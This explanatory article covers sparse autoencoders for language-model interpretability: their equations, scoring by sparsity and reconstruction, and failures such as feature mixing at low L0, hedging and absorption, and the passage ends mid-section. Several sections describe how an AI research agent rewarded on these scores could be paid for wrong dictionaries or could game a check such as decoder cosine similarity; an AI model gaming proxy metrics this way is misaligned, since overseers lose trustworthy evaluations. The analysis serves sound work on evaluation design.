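# How sparse autoencoders fail when optimized for sparsity and reconstruction

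## How sparse autoencoders work and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. An SAE rewrites this list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can recognize, such as legal vocabulary or words that begin with W. Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, which fires when the SAE uses that direction.

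*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) did the same for two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

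Researchers mostly score an SAE on how few latents it uses per activation and how closely it reconstructs the activation. Both scores can improve while the dictionary gets worse. This was already awkward when people only read the scores, and it becomes a practical problem when someone rewards an AI agent for improving them.

### Why activations need unpacking

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a language model represents each concept as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions present, each scaled by its strength. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Here, "feature" means such a concept or direction in the model, whether or not any latent tracks it.

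A 512-dimensional space can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is a proposed explanation of how the model represents them: it stores extra features along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. Cunningham and colleagues explain that superposition helps only when features are rarely active, because otherwise the interference cancels the gain. Superposition also makes individual neurons respond to unrelated things, so finding the features requires searching for directions instead of looking at single neurons.

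If only a few features are active at once, a dictionary of the true features should reconstruct any activation from a few entries, so researchers look for a dictionary that does this. They use sparsity as a proxy for correctness because nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check the dictionary against.

### The equations

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into latent values $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

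$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In the original recipe $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

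The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Researchers would like to penalize L0, the number of latents that fire, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute.

The substitute penalty is a small, early example of an SAE score that can improve without the SAE getting better. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

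The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that latents take values smaller than they should. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose correct value is 1. If the latent's value is $z$ and the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + z$. This is smallest at $z = 1/2$, so the trained SAE gives the latent half its correct value. The paper's Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select which latents fire and another to estimate how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first.

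### Four ways to set L0

With ReLU and an L1 penalty, L0 is a by-product. The researcher picks $\lambda$, trains, counts the active latents and tries again.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to large language models, keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$, so the loss needs no L1 penalty, though it usually includes an auxiliary term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

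TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however little information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations. The average is still $k$, but in the paper's experiments some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, the method replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in multiple batches, so that the code for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

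JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$, sets values below it to zero, and passes values above it through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) penalizes L0 directly, with the term $\lambda\|z\|_0$. Because L0 has no usable gradient, the paper estimates how the average loss would respond to a small shift in each threshold, using the inputs that put the latent's value very close to its threshold. L0 again depends on $\lambda$. The paper also describes a penalty that grows with the distance from a chosen L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, uses a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches its target.

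### The basic scores, on a small example

L0, as a score, is the average number of active latents per input. Reconstruction error is the mean of $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. Explained variance puts that error on a scale that does not depend on how large the activations are:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation would get 0. Some papers instead report the fraction on the right, called normalized error or fraction of variance unexplained.

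In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, all offsets are zero, and the data consists of two activations, (1.0, 1.5) and (2.0, 0).

1. Encoding multiplies each activation by each direction. The first activation gives 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8, the second 2.0, 0 and 1.2.
2. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the 1.8 and the 2.0.
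3. Decoding gives 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44) for the first activation and (2.0, 0) for the second.
4. The squared errors are 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01 and 0, so the reconstruction error is 0.005 at an L0 of 1. The variance of the two activations is 0.8125, and explained variance comes to 1 − 0.005/0.8125, or about 0.994.

BatchTopK with $k = 1$, or JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.6, would keep the same two values. Plain ReLU keeps every positive value, for an L0 of 2.5. Lowering the encoder offsets by 1.5 also brings ReLU's L0 down to 1, but it shrinks the surviving values to 0.3 and 0.5. The error rises to 2.255, and explained variance falls to about −1.8, which is worse than guessing the average. Training can repair much of this by enlarging the encoder weights, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU because its separate threshold avoids the problem.

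The first activation can also be written exactly with two latents, as 1.0 of the first direction plus 1.5 of the second. If the model built the activation from those two features, the correct code uses one more latent than the third direction alone and removes an error of only 0.01. Under a budget of one latent, the third direction gives a much lower error than either of the other two. L0 and reconstruction error can't be used to tell that it is the wrong answer.

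### Two scores that involve a language model

Not every part of an activation matters equally to what the model does next, so researchers also insert the reconstructions into the running model and measure its cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for poor next-token predictions. Loss recovered places the result between two anchors:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{SAE}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

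Here $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero, and $CE_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model. If a model has a loss of 3.0 normally, 12.0 with zeroed activations and 3.3 with reconstructions, loss recovered is 8.7/9, or about 97 percent.

That figure makes SAEs look better than they are. Its baseline is the loss after zeroing the residual stream, the main channel between a model's layers, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores near the top. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Many papers therefore report the increase in loss itself, sometimes called delta loss.

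The auto-interpretability score measures how well a short explanation of a latent predicts where it fires. A language model writes the explanation from passages on which the latent fires, and a language model then uses the explanation to make the predictions. Cunningham and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual latent values. A latent explained as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one explained as legal terms and court references scored 0.19. In *SAEBench*, now the standard suite of SAE evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead have the model choose which passages in a set would make the latent fire, and count the correct answers. In *Jumping Ahead*, the model made its predictions on the same passages used to write the explanation, with the true values hidden. Because the methods differ, scores from different papers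 may not be comparable.

### How the frontier became the usual evidence

An SAE can reconstruct its input better simply by using more latents. To compare architectures fairly, researchers train several SAEs of each kind at different sparsity levels and plot each one's fidelity against its L0. The curve through the best points is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and an architecture counts as an improvement if its curve is better at every L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues plotted these curves for SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They varied sparsity by changing $\lambda$ for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs and $k$ for TopK SAEs.

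SAEs compared on such a plot should have the same width, because a wider SAE can reconstruct more accurately at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair for this reason, and note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly while revealing no structure. The comparison should also account for training compute. The Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much compute to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with a ReLU SAE that had 50 percent more latents, and still found that the Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. The ranking can also depend on how fidelity is measured. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at $k = 16$.

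The sparsity-reconstruction frontier became the dominant way to score SAEs largely because the alternatives were so poor at distinguishing architectures. In *Jumping Ahead*, five human raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three architectures about equally interpretable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the SAEBench metrics and found none that separated SAEs as cleanly and stably as reconstruction error. He also trained four close variants of one architecture from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven were reconstruction metrics. This is good evidence that reconstruction error is precise, but not that it measures the right thing. Karvonen and colleagues say the frontier dominates SAE development, but they regard it as necessary rather than sufficient.

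L0 and reconstruction error are attractive as an automatic reward because computing them takes only text and the two networks, with no human labels or judge model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which still reports both among its core metrics, used 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens for the loss-based scores and 32,000 for the sparsity statistics. The full SAEBench suite is designed to finish within one to two hours per SAE, but its results are noisy enough to require several seeds and several L0 values. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an account of an AI agent working on SAE design, puts the compute cost of properly testing one architecture change on SAEBench at $1,000 or more. It also notes that such agents benefit from clear numbers and quick iterations, both of which reconstruction error at a given L0 provides.

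### Gradient descent and the agent

Gradient descent and the agent both optimize an SAE that the agent submits. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of one SAE during training to lower the loss, and most of the known failures start there. In feature absorption, for example, a general latent stops firing where a more specific one can represent its direction. This reduces the number of active latents without worsening reconstruction, so gradient descent produces it even without an agent.

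The agent searches over SAE designs. It has each one trained, reads the scores and keeps the best-scoring design. If a design scores better because it permits more absorption, an agent that ranks by the sparsity-reconstruction frontier will keep it, even without knowing that absorption exists. Choosing between two of the architectures in the SynthSAEBench experiments, an agent that used only the frontier would keep Matching Pursuit SAEs and discard Matryoshka SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each time subtracting what the last one explained. They improved reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also rebuild the activation from nested subsets of their latents, matched the true features best but had poor explained variance.

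| Lever | What the agent can change | How it can move the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Activation function, encoder, nested subsets | A more flexible encoder can lower error at the same L0 |
| Loss | Sparsity penalty, auxiliary terms | Less shrinkage, or pressure toward a different dictionary |
| Width | Number of latents | More latents make low error easier at any L0 |
| L0 | $k$, $\lambda$, a target, a schedule during training | Moves the SAE along the frontier and decides where the comparison takes place |
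| Seed | Random starting weights, order of the data | Many runs give many chances of a lucky one |
| Data | Training text, number of tokens, tokens in the evaluation | Longer training lowers error; the choice of evaluation tokens shifts both averages |

The random seed affects reconstruction error less than it affects most other scores. When Chanin compared four close variants using three seeds, a different variant scored best with each seed on several metrics, including how accurately a single latent identifies a labelled concept. An agent that adds such metrics to its reward and trains each design only once will often be rewarded for a lucky seed.

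An SAE's average L0 depends on which tokens are counted, which is easy to overlook. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE used very few latents on the token that marks the beginning of a sequence, so including or excluding that token changes the average L0 even if the SAE's weights stay the same. *Jumping Ahead* excludes such special tokens from its averages. Either convention works for a comparison, as long as the agent doesn't choose it after seeing the scores.

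## Setting the sparsity level: when a wrong dictionary outscores the right one

If an SAE is allowed fewer active latents than there are features in the input, it has to leave some features unrepresented. Training can reduce the resulting error by tilting the latents that do fire toward the missing features. This makes the dictionary wrong, but gives it a lower reconstruction error than the correct one at the same L0.

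### Two features and one active latent

Suppose the inputs are made of two perpendicular features of length 1. One occurs alone in 80 percent of inputs, and both occur together in the other 20 percent. The SAE has one latent for each feature, but only the latent with the larger value fires on each input. The encoder and decoder use the same directions.

The true dictionary perfectly reconstructs any feature that appears alone. When both features are present, it reconstructs only one, which gives a squared error of 1, so its expected error is 0.20.

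Now rotate each latent by an angle $t$ toward the other feature. A lone feature now costs $\sin^2 t$, because the latent no longer points straight along it. An input with both features has a squared length of 2, and the latent captures $(\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 + \sin 2t$ of that, leaving an error of $1 - \sin 2t$. The expected error is

$$E(t) = 0.8\,\sin^2 t + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2t)$$

| Rotation | Error from lone features | Error from pairs | Total |
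|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (true dictionary) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5° | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.171 |
| 13.3° (lowest error) | 0.042 | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| 25° | 0.143 | 0.047 | 0.190 |
| 45° | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

Any rotation up to about 26.6 degrees gives a lower error than the correct dictionary, and the best one lowers the error by 24 percent. For small angles, the error a rotation adds grows with $t^2$ while the error it removes grows with $t$, so a slight rotation always helps if the features ever occur together. Even if they occurred together in only 5 percent of inputs, the best rotation would be about 3 degrees.

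The inputs contain 1.2 features on average. An SAE allowed an average of 1.2 active latents per input, with the number varying as needed, could reconstruct every input with the true dictionary, so mixing features would not improve reconstruction.

### What the theorems prove

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two versions of this result. Theorem F.1 covers two perpendicular features and a single active latent. They prove it by tilting one latent and comparing errors when the features co-occur often. In their numerical example, the first feature appears alone in 40 percent of inputs and with the second in another 40 percent, and mixing the features reduces the expected error from 0.4 to 0.154.

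Theorem F.2 is more general. It allows any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each, and a TopK rule that keeps $K$ latents. The proof tilts latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, and asks how the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ responds. The inputs that matter are those where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. If $A$ is that event and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, then

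$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

Both strengths are positive, so the slope is negative whenever $A$ has nonzero probability. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there will move away from it. The theorem gives the direction of the first step but not how far the mixing goes.

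The proof assumes perpendicular features, an encoder that shares the decoder's weights, and no constant offsets. It applies whenever some inputs have more than $K$ active features, not only when L0 is below the true average. Under plain TopK, some inputs exceed $K$ even when $K$ equals the average, as long as the number of active features varies between inputs. BatchTopK avoids this by giving more latents to inputs with more active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately and expect it to behave like BatchTopK, but their theorem suggests that TopK would mix features at L0 values where BatchTopK does not.

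### Fifty known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on artificial activations built from 50 perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature fired on 34.5 percent of inputs and the rarest on 5 percent, with random correlations between the features' firings. On average, 11 features were active per input, a number the paper calls the true L0. With L0 set to 11, the SAEs learned all 50 features exactly. With L0 set to 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

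The paper then compared this L0 = 5 SAE with a ground-truth SAE that had the 50 true features written into its weights and the same L0. On 100,000 inputs, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the ground-truth SAE 4.88. Trained SAEs reconstructed better at every L0 below 11, including L0 = 1, where their latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, concludes that a researcher who invented a training method that always found the true features would see it lose on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity and discard it.

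The gap appears even when L0 is only slightly too low. Another post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, used 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. An SAE trained at an L0 of 4 had an error of 0.42, while the correct SAE had an error of 0.53 when restricted to its strongest latents, an average of four per input.

### Too many active latents, and the order of mistakes

Setting L0 too high also produces wrong latents, but for a different reason. When L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the input better than the true one. If more latents are active than the input needs, many dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly, so reconstruction error no longer distinguishes the true dictionary from the others.

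How much damage this does is less clear. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents. In the 20-feature model, an L0 of 6 damaged the latents slightly, but an L0 of 8 broke most of them. Both 18 and 8 are a little over 60 percent above the true L0 for their models, so setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low only when the overshoot is modest.

Too high an L0 early in training is also easier to correct later than too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs whose L0 started at either 20 or 2, moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and stayed there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. They attribute this to a local minimum. A low L0 creates strong gradient pressure to mix features, and the SAE then gets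 stuck with those mixtures, whereas the dictionaries learned at a high L0 are not held in place by similar pressure. A schedule for L0 should therefore approach the target from above.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* also tried adding two reconstruction losses, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. With the right weighting, this recovered all 20 features even though neither L0 was correct. The idea is promising but has so far been shown only in a toy model. A reward based on reconstruction error at low L0 would penalize it, because the correct dictionary has higher error there than a wrong one.

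### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, had earlier found the same kind of mixing, which they called feature hedging, in SAEs with too few latents in total. When a feature has no latent of its own, latents for correlated features take on part of its direction, because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

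Their simplest experiment has two features and a single latent. Suppose that the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. By ordinary least squares, the amount of feature 2 that it should include to minimize error is

$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

and the decoder's constant offset takes up the rest. This simplified formula predicts the direction of the mixing in all four of the paper's cases.

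| Relation between the features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Difference | What the trained latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only; the offset learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2 |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
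| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

A strong L1 penalty helps in the third case because the mixed latent also fires on feature 2 alone, which reduces sparsity. It doesn't help when feature 2 fires only if feature 1 does, since the mixed latent then fires no more often than the correct one. It also doesn't help when the features are negatively correlated, because mixing them doesn't raise L0.

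The offset probably also explains why Theorem F.2 and the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* disagree. According to the theorem, co-occurrence alone makes features mix, always in the positive direction. The features in the two-feature example at the start of this section are negatively correlated, yet the best rotation is still toward each other. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five features with a true L0 of 2, using an L0 of 1.8 and starting from the true dictionary, positive correlations gave positive mixing, negative correlations gave negative mixing, and zero correlation gave none. The paper remarks that the proof also covers negative mixing, but the slope in the theorem can't change sign. Unlike the theorem's SAE, the trained SAEs had an offset that could absorb the average of a missing feature, leaving only the correlation to cause mixing.

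Negative mixing matters because most pairs of concepts in language are mostly unrelated. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could acquire a negative component of Harry Potter. Steering the model with that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, a direction that may not be meaningful in the model.

### Narrow dictionaries

A real SAE almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging should occur at any L0. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to trained SAEs and trained them for another 250 million tokens. If the old latents had included parts of features that the new latents learned to represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along the new ones. The paper defines hedging degree as the average size of that shift, minus the shift along 64 random directions. The baseline was a copy trained on the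 same extra tokens without new latents.

On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs. In one SAE, the direction of a new latent for web page style sheets came mostly out of an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets and other files.

Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had only a minor effect on hedging degree. This is weak evidence against the low-L0 result, because hedging degree measures only the mixing that disappears when the SAE gains latents, and extra latents do little to reduce mixing in an SAE that can't activate more of them at once.

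Making an SAE wider therefore reduces hedging but worsens absorption. The nested subsets in Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but the smaller subsets hedge because they are narrow. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller subsets less weight in the loss, with each level weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. The resulting SAEs outperformed both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept. They also scored better on Targeted Probe Perturbation, but Chanin later concluded that researchers should not use that metric at all, so only the probing gain is useful evidence.

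The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the cleanest dictionaries appeared near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even these dictionaries mixed in some of the other 25 features. A suitable L0 may therefore become unsuitable when an agent changes the width.

### Using the decoder to find a suitable L0

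Nobody can count the active features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should resemble each other more than they otherwise would. For an SAE of width $h$ with decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, decoder pairwise cosine similarity is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

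In the two-feature example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the true dictionary and $\sin 2t \approx 0.45$ for the dictionary with the lowest error. Computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ requires only the decoder weights, but a single value means little, so the researcher has to train SAEs at many L0 values and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

In the 50-feature model, the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It stayed close to the true value when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs also tended to settle near the correct L0 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

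The language-model results are less clear. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was nearly flat over a long range above 200 and had its lowest point somewhere in that range, so the paper relies on the bend in the curve instead of the minimum.

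On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Both kinds of SAE did poorly on probing at low L0, but JumpReLU kept much more of its performance at high L0 than BatchTopK did. From these results, the paper puts the right L0 for the layer at around 200 to 250. Most of the SAEs it found in public collections have an L0 below 100.

The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing is the best evidence that the toy-model result carries over to language models, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't use the human labels that probing relies on. But the evidence comes from a few layers of two small models, and the agreement is weaker at high L0. Probing is also noisy, as Chanin found in his audit of SAEBench. The evidence is enough to conclude that an L0 of 20 is too low for these models, but not to choose between 180 and 250.

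$c_{\text{dec}}$ can also miss local problems. An SAE with 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs, so a few hundred badly mixed latents would barely change the average. A high value does not identify the cause either. Under absorption, the specific latent's decoder direction includes the general feature, which makes the two latents' directions similar even when enough latents are active.

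### Whether a real model has a right L0

*the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the strongest version of the claim, that the only valid L0 is the true one. A toy model has a true L0 because the researcher decides which features are active. There are several reasons to doubt that a language model has one.

The number of active features probably varies with the input. *SoftSAE* (2026) therefore argues that no fixed number of latents is optimal, and trains an SAE that adjusts the number for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the text's complexity from the activation and allows more latents for complex text. This variation is a good objection to TopK, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU already let the number vary, and their average number of active latents can still be too low.

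A single average L0 can also suit some latents and not others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by projecting activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. Strong mixing should spread the projections widely around zero, as it did at L0 values of 10 and 2,000. The spread was narrow at 200 and narrower at 750, but at 750 a second group of large projections also appeared. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU copes better with a high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

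A harder problem is that a model might have a practically endless supply of weak features. When a commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* raised this possibility, the author replied that L0 counts only the features active at once, which is "hopefully" a small number however many exist. But if each activation contains a few strong features and a long tail of faint ones, there is no single true L0, because the count depends on how faint a feature can be and still be included. The toy models cannot settle this, because their features all fire with roughly equal strength. The paper also assumes that features are linear directions, which may not be true of all of them.

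These objections weaken the idea of one exact L0 more than the case against very low values. Theorem F.2 requires only that some inputs have an active feature whose latent is left out, and a long tail of faint features would make such inputs more common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0 than for finding the best one.

No other group appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal as of October 2026. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) comes closest to a contrary result. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 known features in 64 dimensions, and made some features fire only when others did, expecting to see merged latents. No SAE merged two features by the paper's strict definition, but none recovered the full dictionary either. They reconstructed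 the data almost perfectly with latents that mostly pointed far from any true feature. Another 3,300 runs with a more standard training procedure had the same outcome.

This is, if anything, an extreme case of too high an L0, so it does not test a low one. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with at least 75 active latents in a 64-dimensional space, enough to reconstruct nearly anything without the right directions. Plascencia does show that proving which dictionary minimizes a loss is not enough to predict what training will find, and that caution also applies to Theorem F.1. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis, concludes that SAEs generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. A correct L0 may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a correct dictionary.

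### Which rewards pay for mixing

Anyone who rewards an agent for lower reconstruction error must choose the L0 at which to measure it. The comparison below is an inference from the toy models and theorems, not the result of training agents under the different rewards.

| Reward | Does it pay for mixing? | What the agent would be led to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error at one fixed L0, set too low | Yes | Keep the designs that mix features most effectively |
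| Error at one fixed L0, set about right | Not for mixing caused by low L0, but still for hedging caused by narrow width | Find a dictionary close to the true one, as far as the width allows |
| Area under the frontier | Yes, over every part of the range that is too low | Work on the low-L0 end, where mixing gains most |
| Error at an L0 chosen by the agent | Depends on the price of an active latent | Choose too few latents if the price is high, too many if it is low |

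The area under the frontier is a poor reward because it includes values of L0 at which a wrong dictionary outscores the right one, though it seems the fairest of these because it doesn't depend on a single choice of L0. In the 50-feature model, a method that always found the true dictionary would tie with ordinary training at an L0 of 11 and lose at every lower value, by 2.15 at an L0 of 5. No result at 11 could make up for those losses. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a frontier from an L0 of 20 to 200 would lie almost entirely in the range where the evidence suggests mixing.

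Letting the agent choose L0 requires a penalty on each active latent, since otherwise it would use as many as possible. Suppose the agent minimizes error plus $\mu$ times L0 in the two-feature example. With the true dictionary, this total is $1.2\mu$ at 1.2 latents per input and $0.20 + \mu$ at one latent per input, so an agent restricted to that dictionary would cut L0 to 1 only if $\mu$ were above 1. With the mixed dictionary, the total at one latent per input is $0.153 + \mu$, so the agent would make the cut once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.76. For $\mu$ between about 0.76 and 1, the agent would choose too low an L0 only because mixing reduces the error at one latent per input.

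A fixed L0 is the best of the three, provided that the evaluator chooses it from their own sweep and also fixes the width. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, current evidence supports an L0 of 200 to 250. An evaluator who is unsure should err slightly high, because mixing features lowers reconstruction error when L0 is too low. The evaluator should repeat the sweep for each new model, layer or width, and can check the agent's method on artificial data such as SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the true L0 at 34.

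$c_{\text{dec}}$ should not be part of the reward. An agent rewarded for lowering it could add a training penalty that pushes decoder directions apart, which would improve the score even if the latents came no closer to the model's features. It is more useful as a check that the evaluator runs on finished SAEs. The evaluator should also look for any such penalty in the training code.

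## Feature absorption: general latents that fail to fire

Even when L0 is high enough, an SAE can damage its dictionary by using fewer active latents. When one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the SAE can build the general direction into the specific latent and leave the general latent off whenever the specific one fires. The general latent then has gaps that nobody would guess from the examples on which it fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

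The gaps matter most when someone uses a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to track deceptive text could fire on every deceptive example a researcher inspects and still fail to fire on an arbitrary set of others.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one of them, a layer 3 SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to fire on tokens that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it catches), is 0.81. Chanin and colleagues noticed that it does not fire on "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter. Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

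They trained a linear probe to test whether latent 1085 carries the missing information. The probe is a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S" in the model's activations. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words that activate it, so the two contribute similar amounts along the probe direction.

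They then ran two ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure the effect. The model saw a few words with their first letters and had to give the first letter of "short". They measured how far the model's raw score for S exceeded its average score for the other letters.

1. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced this margin by more than 6. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.
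2. Removing the probe direction from latent 1085 before ablating it made the effect disappear. The model was therefore relying on the latent's "starts with S" component and not on the rest of what it represents about the word.

### What absorption saves

Suppose a parent feature is present in 25 percent of inputs and a child feature in 5 percent, always together with the parent. Their directions are perpendicular, and each feature has a strength of 1 when present.

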